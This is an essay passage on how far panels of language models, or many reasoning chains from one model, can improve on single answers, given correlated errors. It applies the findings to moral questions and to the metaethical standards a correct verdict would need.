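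For repeated runs of one model, the correlation comes from differences in competence between questions. Bay and Yearick show that *r* is the variance of question-level competence divided by p(1 − p), where *p* is now the average competence. *r* is zero if competence is the same on every question, and 1 if the model is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others, in which case a thousand runs are worth no more than one. The model at 0.80 and 0.20 has an *r* of about 0.32, so any number of runs on one question is worth at most 3.1 independent votes. For the model at 0.95 and 0.45, *r* is about 0.28 and the maximum is 3.5.

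Yet the model at 0.95 and 0.45, with its higher average competence and more effective votes, has a much lower limit under majority voting. The formula measures how precisely the proportion of correct votes estimates average competence, not how often the majority is right. It is most useful for testing a model. A thousand runs on one question estimate the model's average competence about as precisely as one run on each of three different questions, so a tester with a fixed number of runs should spread them over more questions.

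Liu shows that average accuracy and the correlation between votes reveal little about the accuracy of large panels. Running a model twice on each of a set of questions with known answers is enough to estimate both. For an average of 0.62 and a correlation of 0.32, his formulas put the accuracy of a three-vote majority between 0.59 and 0.70, but the limit for a huge panel could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.94. That limit depends on how many questions the model has a better than even chance of answering correctly, and two runs per question cannot determine this when its chance on many questions is close to one half. Even this test is hard to carry out in ethics, because questions with agreed answers are scarce and probably easier than the rest.

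### When correlation does less damage

Some forms of dependence leave a large panel almost infallible. Boland, Proschan and Tong modelled one of these in 1989, in which a group has an opinion leader who does not vote. Each voter copies the leader's opinion with a fixed probability and otherwise relies on their own judgment. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that if the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is the square of the probability of copying.

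Suppose the voters and the leader each have a competence of 0.6, and each voter copies the leader 10 per cent of the time. When the leader is wrong, each voter is still right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so a large enough panel outvotes the leader's mistake. If voters copy 20 per cent of the time, that probability falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and a very large panel is wrong whenever the leader is, which makes it only 60 per cent accurate, the same as the leader. The outcome changes at a copying probability of one sixth, where the correlation between any two votes is only about 0.028.

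A weak common influence can be harmless, but a slightly stronger one can remove everything a very large panel gains from its size if it pushes voters' chance of being right below one half. With 20 per cent copying, the correlation between votes is 0.04 and the effective number of votes can reach 25. A majority of 25 independent voters, each with a 0.6 chance of being right, would be right about 85 per cent of the time, far more often than the very large panel with its opinion leader.

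Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a more general result that covers plurality voting and many other rules besides majority voting. Some voters may be strongly correlated with each other, as long as the average correlation over all pairs shrinks to zero as the population grows. If each voter also leans towards the correct answer by some minimum margin, the accuracy of the vote approaches 1. For a yes-or-no question, this follows from the variance formula above. If *r* goes to zero as *n* grows, so does the variance of the proportion of correct votes, and so does the probability of a majority for the wrong answer.

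Pivato thinks that social networks can meet this condition. In a city of n people where each person's vote has a correlation of 0.5 with the votes of 100 friends and none with anyone else's, the average correlation is 50/(n − 1). The effective number of votes is then n/51, which is about 19,600 for a million people and grows in proportion to the population. Pivato's theorem allows a few people to have enormous numbers of friends, provided the average number grows more slowly than the population. It does not cover a network in which any two people have the same chance of being connected and that chance stays fixed as the population grows, because the average number of friends then grows in proportion to the population.

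Pivato's condition also excludes cases where the same evidence misleads everyone, since such evidence correlates every pair of voters. Copies of one model fail the condition too, because each new copy is as correlated with the others as they are with one another, so adding copies does not lower the average correlation. Panels of different models could do better if the models had different blind spots, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used the formula and found that nine different models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

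## How independent language models are in practice

The nine models that were worth about two independent votes came from seven developers, so the panel was about as varied as a buyer could make it. Guneet Kohli, a researcher at Apple, describes the test in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. In most of the test, the models read two sentences and had to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the first sentence might say that a man is playing a guitar on a stage, and the second that a musician is performing for an audience. Many people would say the first implies the second, though a careful reader might object that the seats could be empty.

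Kohli took 1,000 such pairs from each of two collections and 1,000 items from a third, in which the voter picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct.

On the first collection, the models were right 67.5 per cent of the time on average. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, while independent voters with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

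On the first collection, the panel's vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for its best member, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In a simulation where the models kept their error rates but voted independently, the panel reached about 94 per cent. Kohli found that dropping any one of six of the nine members made the panel more accurate. The best single model was more accurate than the panel on the second collection (84.2 against 77.7 per cent) and the third (91.2 against 88.7 per cent).

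More complex ways of weighting the votes hardly improved accuracy. Weighting each model by its accuracy on other items raised the panel from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key, lowered accuracy to 70.7 per cent, probably because it overrates models that make the same mistakes. Weights that discount overlapping errors gave 72.4 per cent on the first collection but reduced accuracy on the third from 88.7 to 86.2 per cent.

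### An answer key made by voting

Kohli's answer key is the result of a vote, so it is not a procedure-independent standard. On the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35 per cent of the annotators had given the same answer as the panel. Some of these shared errors may be good readings of an ambiguous sentence.

Ambiguity does not fully explain the correlation. On items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. They were worth 1.99 on RewardBench, where models pick the better of two replies and are scored against a fixed answer key.

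Kohli also estimated that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice the figure for the models. This comparison is biased in favor of people because the key records what most annotators said. On every item, a randomly chosen annotator is therefore more likely to give the "correct" label than any other label. If most annotators make a mistake, the key counts it as the right answer, whereas a mistake shared by most of the models can still be marked wrong.

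### Sharing a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to about 12,000. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option when both were wrong. Among the 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, while random choice among three wrong options would give 33 per cent. Among the 349, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both missed.

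Random choice is a weak baseline, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, so two competent students would also make the same mistakes more often than chance. It is more worrying that pairs of more accurate models had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and designs. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of this, since good models would agree on correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

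Newer models show the same tendency. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written by law students and lawyers and checked by experts. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 per cent of the time, which was better than 11 of the models and worse than the other four. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent. If the models had kept their individual accuracies but erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

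Some of the hardest questions concerned a document the models had not seen or a court ruling too recent for their training data. Missing evidence, like misleading evidence, is a common cause of errors across models, and adding votes cannot supply it.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. The figure is therefore no evidence for Manrique and colleagues' view that the group in some sense knows the answer.

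When there are more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even if most voters are wrong, provided their wrong answers differ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that wrong answers can easily differ on an open-ended mathematics problem, because there are many ways to get it wrong.

A vote on whether farming animals is "wrong" or "permissible" has only one mistaken answer, so all the mistaken voters agree, though different voters can be mistaken on different questions. Agreement among different models is therefore weaker evidence on a yes-or-no moral question than on a problem whose answer could be any number.

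### Whether a different developer helps

People who build a panel of models from different companies presumably hope that the models have different blind spots. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) give some support for this in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. On medical questions, models from the same company had much more closely correlated errors than models from different companies.

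Other evidence is less encouraging. In Kohli's test, two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437, only slightly above the average of 0.389 for models from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Colombian law questions, models of similar ability tended to give similar answers regardless of which company made them. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also made.

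Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, programs, and answers to questions about which many people hold misconceptions. After adjusting for ability, they found no clear difference in correlation between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families, but repeated runs of one model were almost perfectly correlated.

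It is difficult to choose a good panel because the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, while weaker models may add variety but are wrong more often.

The evidence conflicts on whether models' errors become less alike when they reason for longer. When Kohli asked the nine models to reason step by step, their error correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0 to 69.2 per cent. Li and Hai got the opposite result with 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models were less prone to approve the same false claims and misconceptions when they reasoned first. Eight leading commercial models showed no clear change, but so few pairs could be compared that a real effect might have been missed.

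### How accurate a mixed panel could become

Turkmen and colleagues, and Li and Hai, use the same model of shared errors to work out how well a very large panel could do. In this model, each voter gets a score on each question and is wrong if the score falls below a threshold. One part of the score is common to all voters and reflects how easy the question is for models in general. The other part is specific to each voter. Both parts follow a bell curve. The latent correlation, ρ, is the share of the score's variance that comes from the common part.

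In a huge panel the private parts cancel out, so the majority is wrong only when the common part alone falls below the threshold. If each voter is right with probability *p*, above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse.

Li and Hai found an average latent correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families, with most pairs between 0.24 and 0.85. This result largely agrees with Kohli's 0.391, which is an ordinary correlation. For two voters who are each right 80 per cent of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37.

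| Accuracy of each model | Limit at ρ = 0.24 | Limit at ρ = 0.60 | Limit at ρ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.628 | 0.608 |
| 0.70 | 0.858 | 0.751 | 0.715 |
| 0.80 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.819 |
| 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.951 | 0.918 |

With a typical correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of different models, each right 80 per cent of the time, would form a panel that is right only 86 per cent of the time. If one long reflection raised a single model's accuracy from 80 to 87 per cent, that model would beat any such panel. If the models were independent, it would have to be nearly infallible to beat a very large panel.

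The formula may overestimate how accurate panels are, because it rules out the cases in the previous section where a large panel is less accurate than its members. Li and Hai's data include one such case. Panels of 25 models were better than panels of three at checking facts, programs and misconceptions, but slightly worse at checking mathematics, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing.

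### Panels that beat their best member

Some panels make fewer errors than the best single model. Turkmen and colleagues converted medical exam questions into true-or-false statements and put them to 12 models. They built each panel by starting with the most accurate model and repeatedly adding whichever one contributed the most new information. They also replaced the majority vote with a table that records, for each pattern of votes, which answer had usually been correct. Their best five-model panel had an error rate of 16.3 per cent, compared with about 16.9 per cent for the best single model. On a general-knowledge test, the error rates were 14.1 per cent for a six-model panel and about 15 per cent for the best model.

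The votes on one of the medical statements, that nerve cells transport material along their fibres in both directions, show how variety can help. The statement is true, but a group of strong models, nearly all from OpenAI, rejected it. A group from four companies, with lower average accuracy, accepted it by three votes to one. Still, the overall gains were less than one percentage point, and to get them the researchers needed thousands of statements with known answers to choose the models and fill in the table.

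Small specialised models have also done well when combined. In *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs*, Elgabry and Hamdi (2025) trained five of them to recognise six emotions in tweets, and gave more weight to models that were confident and had a good record. The panel scored 93.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure lowered by both false alarms and missed cases. The best of five larger models scored 93.2, but the comparison is not entirely even, because Elgabry and Hamdi retrained the small models completely for the task and adjusted only a small part of the large ones.

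An earlier study by Bárcena Ruiz and Gil Herrera, whose results Elgabry and Hamdi reprint, is a better test of voting itself. The study's jury of five small models scored 93.7 on the same collection of tweets, and its best member scored 92.9. The members were all good at the task and close in ability, so adding the weaker ones did little harm.

Reports that favour independence do not always measure the correlation between models' errors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the errors of different models are independent enough for voting to help with classification. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026), about matching products to shoppers' searches, cites a disagreement rate of 14.2 per cent between two of its three models. But a disagreement rate is hard to interpret without the models' accuracy. On a yes-or-no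 task, two models with that disagreement rate have an error correlation of about 0.2 if each is right 90 per cent of the time, and more than 0.5 if each is right 80 per cent of the time.

### The average member and the best one

Many of these results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare panels with different baselines. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large AI judge with a panel of smaller ones, and reported better results on six datasets. Kohli points out that they compared the panel with the average judge, not the best one. Kohli's own panel also succeeded when compared with the average judge.

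| Task | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences, 9 models (accuracy) | 67.5 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Colombian law, 15 models (accuracy) | 74.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 |
| Emotions in tweets, 5 small models (F1) | 90.9 | 92.9 | 93.7 |

All three panels were comfortably more accurate than their average member. Only the law panel was much less accurate than its best member, and its members' accuracy varied by far the most, from 57.7 to 90.5 per cent.

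Someone who knows which model is best can just use that one, but finding out takes questions with known answers, and the result may not carry over to new questions. In Kohli's tests, Qwen3-32B came first on one collection of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the other, though the task was the same. The law results are more encouraging, since models ranked in roughly the same order across ten areas of law and in nearly the same order on multiple-choice questions as on written answers. It is much harder to say whether a model that leads in law or science also leads in ethics.

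Using one model to grade others doesn't reliably measure their accuracy. Kim and colleagues graded models by comparing their answers with those of another model, the judge. A judge credits wrong answers that match its own mistakes and gives no credit for correct answers to questions it got wrong. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

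Where nobody has an answer key, as in ethics, a person choosing a model may do little better than pick at random, so it is fairer to compare a panel with its average member. The panel was more accurate than that average by 4.5 percentage points on the first collection of sentence pairs and by nearly 10 on the law questions. This is a good reason to prefer a panel to a short answer from one model. A long reflection would be the better choice only if it improved an average model's accuracy by at least as much.

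Forecasters often score a prediction by its squared distance from the outcome, so lower scores are better. On this measure, averaging several models' forecasts never does worse than the models do on average, however closely their errors are correlated. Votes have no such guarantee. Suppose one model gives an event a 90 per cent chance, another gives it 50 per cent, and the event happens. The models score 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The pooled forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09, which is better than that average but much worse than the first model's score. The guarantee would also hold for moral questions with a correct answer, if each model gave a probability that the act is wrong instead of a bare verdict. But averaging doesn't improve the score when all the models err in the same direction by the same amount.

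### Asking for more than a majority

A panel can require more or fewer approvals than a simple majority. Li and Hai varied the number of approvals a case needed, and weighted wrongful approvals from a quarter to four times as heavily as wrongful rejections. They chose the number using half of their cases and tested it on the other half, where it reduced the weighted total of mistakes by about 16 per cent compared with majority voting. More than four fifths of the reduction came from taking the weights into account, and the rest from modelling the correlations. On the farming question, someone who thinks it worse to permit a wrong than to forbid something harmless could require more than a bare majority for "permissible". But choosing the number well depends on knowing how often the models make each kind of mistake.

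Even unanimous agreement among models is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent when at least one dissented. Agreement was therefore informative, but the models were wrong on 9.1 per cent of the unanimous items, whereas independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by eight voters out of nine, if voters share their mistakes more on cases they should reject than on cases they should approve. A unanimous verdict that animal farming is permissible could be an example, because models trained on the writings of meat-eating societies may all have learned the same excuse for it.

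## Many short chains of reasoning against one long chain

Adding more models to a panel raises its accuracy only so far, because different models make many of the same mistakes. Someone with a fixed budget could instead spend it all on one good model, running it either many times briefly or once at length. Researchers have compared these options mainly on mathematics, science and programming, where they can check the answers. None of the comparisons below includes a moral question, so any lessons for ethics are inferences.

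### Voting among chains

The standard way to pool short chains is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The user gives the model a question and a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The software then samples many chains and returns the most common answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

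Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question. Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent on StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions. It therefore removed about 41 per cent of the errors on GSM8K but only 26 per cent of those on StrategyQA. The baseline was a single chain of ordinary length, so voting used about 40 times as much computation. The comparison showed that voting helps, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

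### Slips and misconceptions

Suppose a problem takes 100 steps, the model has a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step, and any slip spoils the calculation. A chain has no slips with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the answer is a number, a plurality vote among many chains can still succeed, because all the chains without slips reach the same number, while a chain that slips at step 12 and another that slips at step 70 will probably reach different numbers. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that, in reasoning generally, sound chains agree on their final answers more often than faulty ones do.

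The table shows how much depends on where the faulty chains end up.

| Answer after a slip | Accuracy of one chain | Accuracy of a vote among 41 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 50 wrong answers, at random | 0.37 | over 0.999 |
| Either of two possible answers, at random | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Always the same wrong answer | 0.37 | 0.04 |

A model can correct slips in a long chain by rechecking its steps. If checking doubles the computation for each step and corrects nine slips in ten, the slip rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and a single chain is right about 90 per cent of the time. The same computation would produce two unchecked chains, which are too few for a majority vote to correct an error.

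Misconceptions are harder to remove than slips. If a model has learned a false rule, nearly every chain that relies on the rule reaches the same wrong answer, and that answer wins the vote. A longer chain has more chances to come across something that conflicts with the rule, but it also has more chances to build on the rule, and a conclusion that many later steps depend on may be harder to give up.

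### Problems whose steps depend on one another

On some problems, one long chain of reasoning can match exponentially many short ones. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Let Me Think!* for a task about networks. The model receives a list of connections between numbered points, in random order. The points form two separate networks, and the model must decide which of two target points is in the same network as a given starting point. It has to move from neighbour to neighbour, and it cannot work out where one step leads until it has taken the step before.

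In the simplest case, each network is a single path. Mirtaheri and colleagues treat a chain of reasoning as a series of look-ups, each of which reveals one point's neighbours. If the paths have 100 connections each, 99 look-ups are always enough to find the answer. With 49 or fewer, the chance of a correct answer is exactly one half, because the look-ups give no evidence for one target over the other. Voting doesn't help then, because a majority of a million independent guesses is still right only half the time.

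They also studied networks in which a chain must guess which way to go at each of a series of junctions. A chain long enough to recover from its wrong turns almost always succeeds. A somewhat shorter chain reaches the target only if it guesses correctly at most of the junctions, so as junctions are added, its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially and the number of votes needed grows exponentially. The proof treats look-ups as a stand-in for what a language model can do in a chain of a given length. Experiments support that assumption, but nobody has proved it.

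Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small models on such networks. In the hardest version, a model trained to search systematically and back out of dead ends succeeded every time, while one trained only on examples of shortest routes almost never produced a valid route. Picking turns at random finds the shortest route in that version about once in 768 tries. If each chain picks turns at random and guesses between the two targets when it misses that route, it is right with probability 0.5007, and a majority vote needs nearly a million chains to be right 90 per cent of the time. A program that can recognise a valid route needs only about 1,200 chains for the same accuracy.

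Three larger open-weight models showed a similar pattern on an easier version of the task. Voting achieved almost nothing until each chain had about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Once the chains were long enough to find the route fairly often, running more of them raised accuracy with less computation than lengthening them further.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared voting and refinement under the same token limit. With voting, a model made three, six or nine separate attempts at a question. With refinement, it made the same number of attempts, but each one continued from those before it. They tested five open-weight models on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Refinement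 was more accurate in 43 of the 45 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with six attempts.

| Model | AIME 2025, refinement | AIME 2025, voting | Science, refinement | Science, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0 | 46.7 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7 | 30.0 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7 | 30.0 | 80.3 | 68.2 |
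| Kimi-K2 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 74.8 | 73.7 |

Across all the comparisons, refinement led by an average of about 19 percentage points in mathematics and 4.5 in science.

The largest gaps probably overstate the advantage of refinement. Sharma and Chopra limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a hard competition problem. A separate attempt that reaches the limit may never produce an answer, whereas refinement can continue from where the previous attempt stopped. Their tables are also inconsistent in places. One lists GPT-OSS-120B at 66.7 per cent on the 2024 examination with six refined attempts, while another lists at most 56.7 per cent.

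Voting also did badly in other tests where each chain had little room to reason. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared a chain of thought with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens, on tasks that require a long series of steps. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, voting did only slightly better than answering without reasoning and far worse than the chain of thought. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, 13 open-weight models had to answer before giving any reasons. On GSM8K, a vote among five such answers was right 34.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for a single answer, while giving one model five times the tokens raised accuracy by 12.4 percentage points. *L1* (2025), which trained models to control how long they reason, found voting "almost always worse" than longer chains at the same token budget, though voting still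 improved every reasoning model tested.

Voting does better against a single long chain when every chain has a high token limit. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 131,072 tokens for each answer to 60 hard mathematics problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one answer, 48 when it criticised and revised that answer, and 50 by a vote among three answers. For Qwen3-Next, revision lowered the number solved from 31 to 30. These differences are small, and revision cost less than generating three answers because it usually stopped well short of its token limit. Using a better model helped more than either method. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 problems with one answer each, for less than the three DeepSeek answers cost at peak prices.

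Many chains can also run at the same time, which shortens the wait. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) therefore measures the total number of tokens, which determines the cost, and the number in the longest chain, which largely determines the delay. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that selecting from many answers written without extended reasoning could beat a single full run of reasoning, with much less delay. Speed matters much less when a civilisation can spend weeks on a moral question than when someone is waiting for a reply.

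### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found that accuracy can rise and then fall as a chain gets longer. Whenever a model was about to stop reasoning, they made it continue by adding the word "Wait". A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 82.2 per cent of GSM8K problems right with an average of 385 tokens of reasoning, 87.3 per cent with 1,100, and only 70.3 per cent with about 16,000. Using a similar number of tokens for separate chains and taking a vote raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points over the model's normal performance.

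Ghosal and colleagues attribute the decline to growing randomness. When they sampled several final answers after each extension, the answers varied more as the reasoning continued. A little more variety can help a model that has settled on a wrong answer, but too much leads it away from right ones. Their models had at most eight billion parameters and were forced to keep reasoning after they would normally have stopped. The experiment is good evidence against forcing models to reason longer, but weaker evidence against long reasoning by models trained to use it.

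Even when models stop by themselves, it can be better to count only the shorter chains. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes starting several chains on the same question and voting among only the first few to finish. With three chains in the vote, this method beat ordinary majority voting, even counting the tokens spent on unfinished chains. Length may be partly a symptom of error, since a chain that has gone wrong could take longer to reach any answer. If so, cutting a good chain short would not improve it.

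### Whether further thought corrects or entrenches

Yang and colleagues give a simple formula for when revision helps. Let *p* be the accuracy of the initial answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision changes accuracy by

(1 − p)r − pd,

which is positive only when *p* is below r/(r + d). Suppose revision corrects 20 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 10 per cent of right ones. It then raises an accuracy of 60 per cent to 62 per cent, but lowers an accuracy of 80 per cent to 76 per cent, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

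Repeated revision can also stop producing different answers. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) tested three methods in which a model repeatedly builds on its earlier answers. In the first, the model summarises its last attempt and tries again; in the second, it criticises and rewrites that attempt; and in the third, it combines several attempts. The researchers looked for attractors, which are sets of similar answers that a run rarely leaves after entering. Across three models and three collections of mathematics problems and games, 53.8 per cent of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds.

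An attractor does no harm if it contains the right answer. Rance and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs that both ended in attractors and shared the same model, method and question. In 15.4 per cent of these pairs, exactly one run was stuck among only wrong answers. The model could evidently reach a right answer to those questions, but one run had settled too early. This entrenchment makes a single long reflection risky, and another run from the same starting point would sometimes have avoided it.

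### Running several long chains

The simplest compromise between one long chain and many very short ones is to divide the budget among several chains, each long enough to work through the problem, and put their answers to a vote. The results on networks support this approach, because voting was worthwhile there only once the chains were long enough to do better than guessing.

Chains can also share their work. In recursive self-aggregation, the third method that Rance and colleagues tested, a model writes several answers, then writes a new set after reading random selections from the old one, and repeats the process. This passes ideas from one chain to another, but it also spreads mistakes. Between 61 and 89 per cent of these runs entered an attractor within four rounds, depending on the model and the questions. *Multi-agent Scaling* suggests that reading more answers adds little. On GSM8K,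 revision raised accuracy by 26.5 percentage points when a model read one other answer and by 26.6 when it read 29.

Rance and colleagues tried switching at random between three models within a run, on the theory that an attractor that traps one model may not trap another. Switching reduced the share of runs that entered an attractor early by 21 percentage points. It also raised the share of problems for which the right answer appeared at some stage, by 3.3 percentage points over the same number of independent attempts. But switching also led runs away from right answers they had already found, so simple mixtures had lower final accuracy than the strongest model alone. Only a schedule that balanced switching with use of the strongest model improved final accuracy, by about two percentage points.

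### What carries over to moral questions

When the only possible verdicts are "wrong" and "permissible", all mistaken chains give the same verdict, as mistaken voters do on panels of different models. Whether most chains are right then depends on how their errors affect the verdict. Suppose some chains about egg farming overlook the killing of male chicks, while others overlook the livelihoods of farmers. If both omissions are equally common and equally important, they may roughly cancel out, as in the middle row of the table of slips. If chains mostly overlook the animals, their errors favour "permissible", and voting cannot remove them.

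Asking for more detailed answers would not give voting the advantage it has in mathematics. If each chain had to give its verdict and its main reason, mistaken chains would spread across more answers, but so would sound ones, since there can be several good reasons for the same verdict. Self-consistency works only when sound chains converge on a single answer that software can recognise and count.

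In programming, it is easier to pick a correct answer from several attempts when the answers can be tested. Yang and colleagues had five models each write three programs for each of 100 problems, giving 500 sets of three. In 457 sets, at least one program was correct. Choosing the program that passed the most of the examples published with the problem gave a correct one in 453 sets, while asking the same model to judge gave one in 376. Much of that gap arose because the judge often returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases raised its total to 437. In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, judging and voting did about equally well, with 186 and 182 correct answers out of 292.

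Moral arguments have no published examples to test them against either. A judge could look for contradictions and factual mistakes, but a model that has learned a moral misconception will probably also apply it when judging. The model's own probabilities are not much help. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM assigned about the same probability to its sound and faulty chains, so weighting votes by those probabilities did not improve accuracy.

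How the votes split is a poor substitute for a checker, because a large majority may be wrong and a divided vote doesn't show that anything has failed. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers dissent in 61 per cent of cases. If each of 14 advisers is right 70 per cent of the time, an 8 to 6 majority is right with probability 0.845. But that calculation requires independent errors and a known competence, and we have neither for a contested moral question.

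Long chains have an advantage in ethics if moral problems resemble the networks, with each conclusion determining what to ask next. Someone who concludes that hens feel pain must then ask how much that pain counts, and then what follows for farms that treat hens well. A chain too short to reach the later questions may produce answers little better than guesses. A long chain could reach them. Along the way, the reasoner might discover that an early premise was mistaken, or might instead get better at defending it. Nobody can measure how often each happens without knowing which verdicts are correct.

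Running several long reflections separately would at least reveal some of the failures. If two reach opposite verdicts on a clearly stated question that has a correct answer, one must be wrong, and a reader can compare their arguments to find where they diverged. If they all agree, the order in which the considerations came up probably made little difference, but the reflections may still share a misconception from training.

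## What would make a moral verdict correct

Anyone who says that a whole panel shares a moral misconception assumes that some other verdict is correct. Philosophers disagree about what could make a moral verdict correct, and some think nothing could. Jury theorems don't settle that dispute, but they apply only if there is a correct answer of some kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what makes an answer correct must not depend on the group's size, its discussion or its method of counting votes.

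In *An epistemic theory of democracy* (2018), Goodin and Spiekermann interpret independence and competence in ways that let jury theorems cover more real political decisions. They also think that several quite different accounts of morality would supply the correct answers that the theorems require. In *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* (2021), Schamberger replies that under each of these accounts some other condition of the theorems fails.

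### The candidate standards

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone believes or wants. On this view, if discrimination against women is wrong, it is wrong even in a society where everybody approves of it. A vote on a moral question would be an attempt to detect such a fact.

Constructivists think that people make moral truths through agreement or a process of reasoning. In one version, a practice is wrong if people would reject it after thinking everything through under fair conditions. A vote on whether a farming practice is wrong would then be a prediction of whether people would reject it after such thinking.

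Under conventionalism, the correct answer is the one that follows from the moral norms in force in a community. What most people do can violate these norms. A country might keep nearly all its hens in cages and still have a firm norm against making animals suffer needlessly. The correct verdict there could be that caging hens is wrong, even if few people had drawn that conclusion.

Under majoritarianism, the correct verdict is the one that is right from the point of view of most of the community, within limits that protect minorities from tyranny. Animals are not counted as part of that community, so the verdict on animal farming depends on people's values. If 60 per cent of a country's people hold values that condemn it, the correct verdict there is "wrong", but it would be "permissible" if the same share held values that allow it.

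Some philosophers deny that moral claims are true or false. On their view, someone who calls farming wrong is only expressing disapproval. Schamberger quotes the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, who thinks that democracy deals largely with questions "not plausibly truth-apt", meaning that their answers cannot be true or false. If the farming question is of this kind, the theorem does not apply to it, and counting the verdicts shows only how many voters disapprove.

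People who hold this view could still let a panel vote on factual questions, such as whether hens feel pain. Goodin and Spiekermann consider restricting their theory to facts, but doubt that anyone can separate facts from values sharply enough in practice. To answer a seemingly factual question such as whether caged hens suffer severely, biologists would first have to decide how much suffering counts as severe.

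### A standard that exists before the vote

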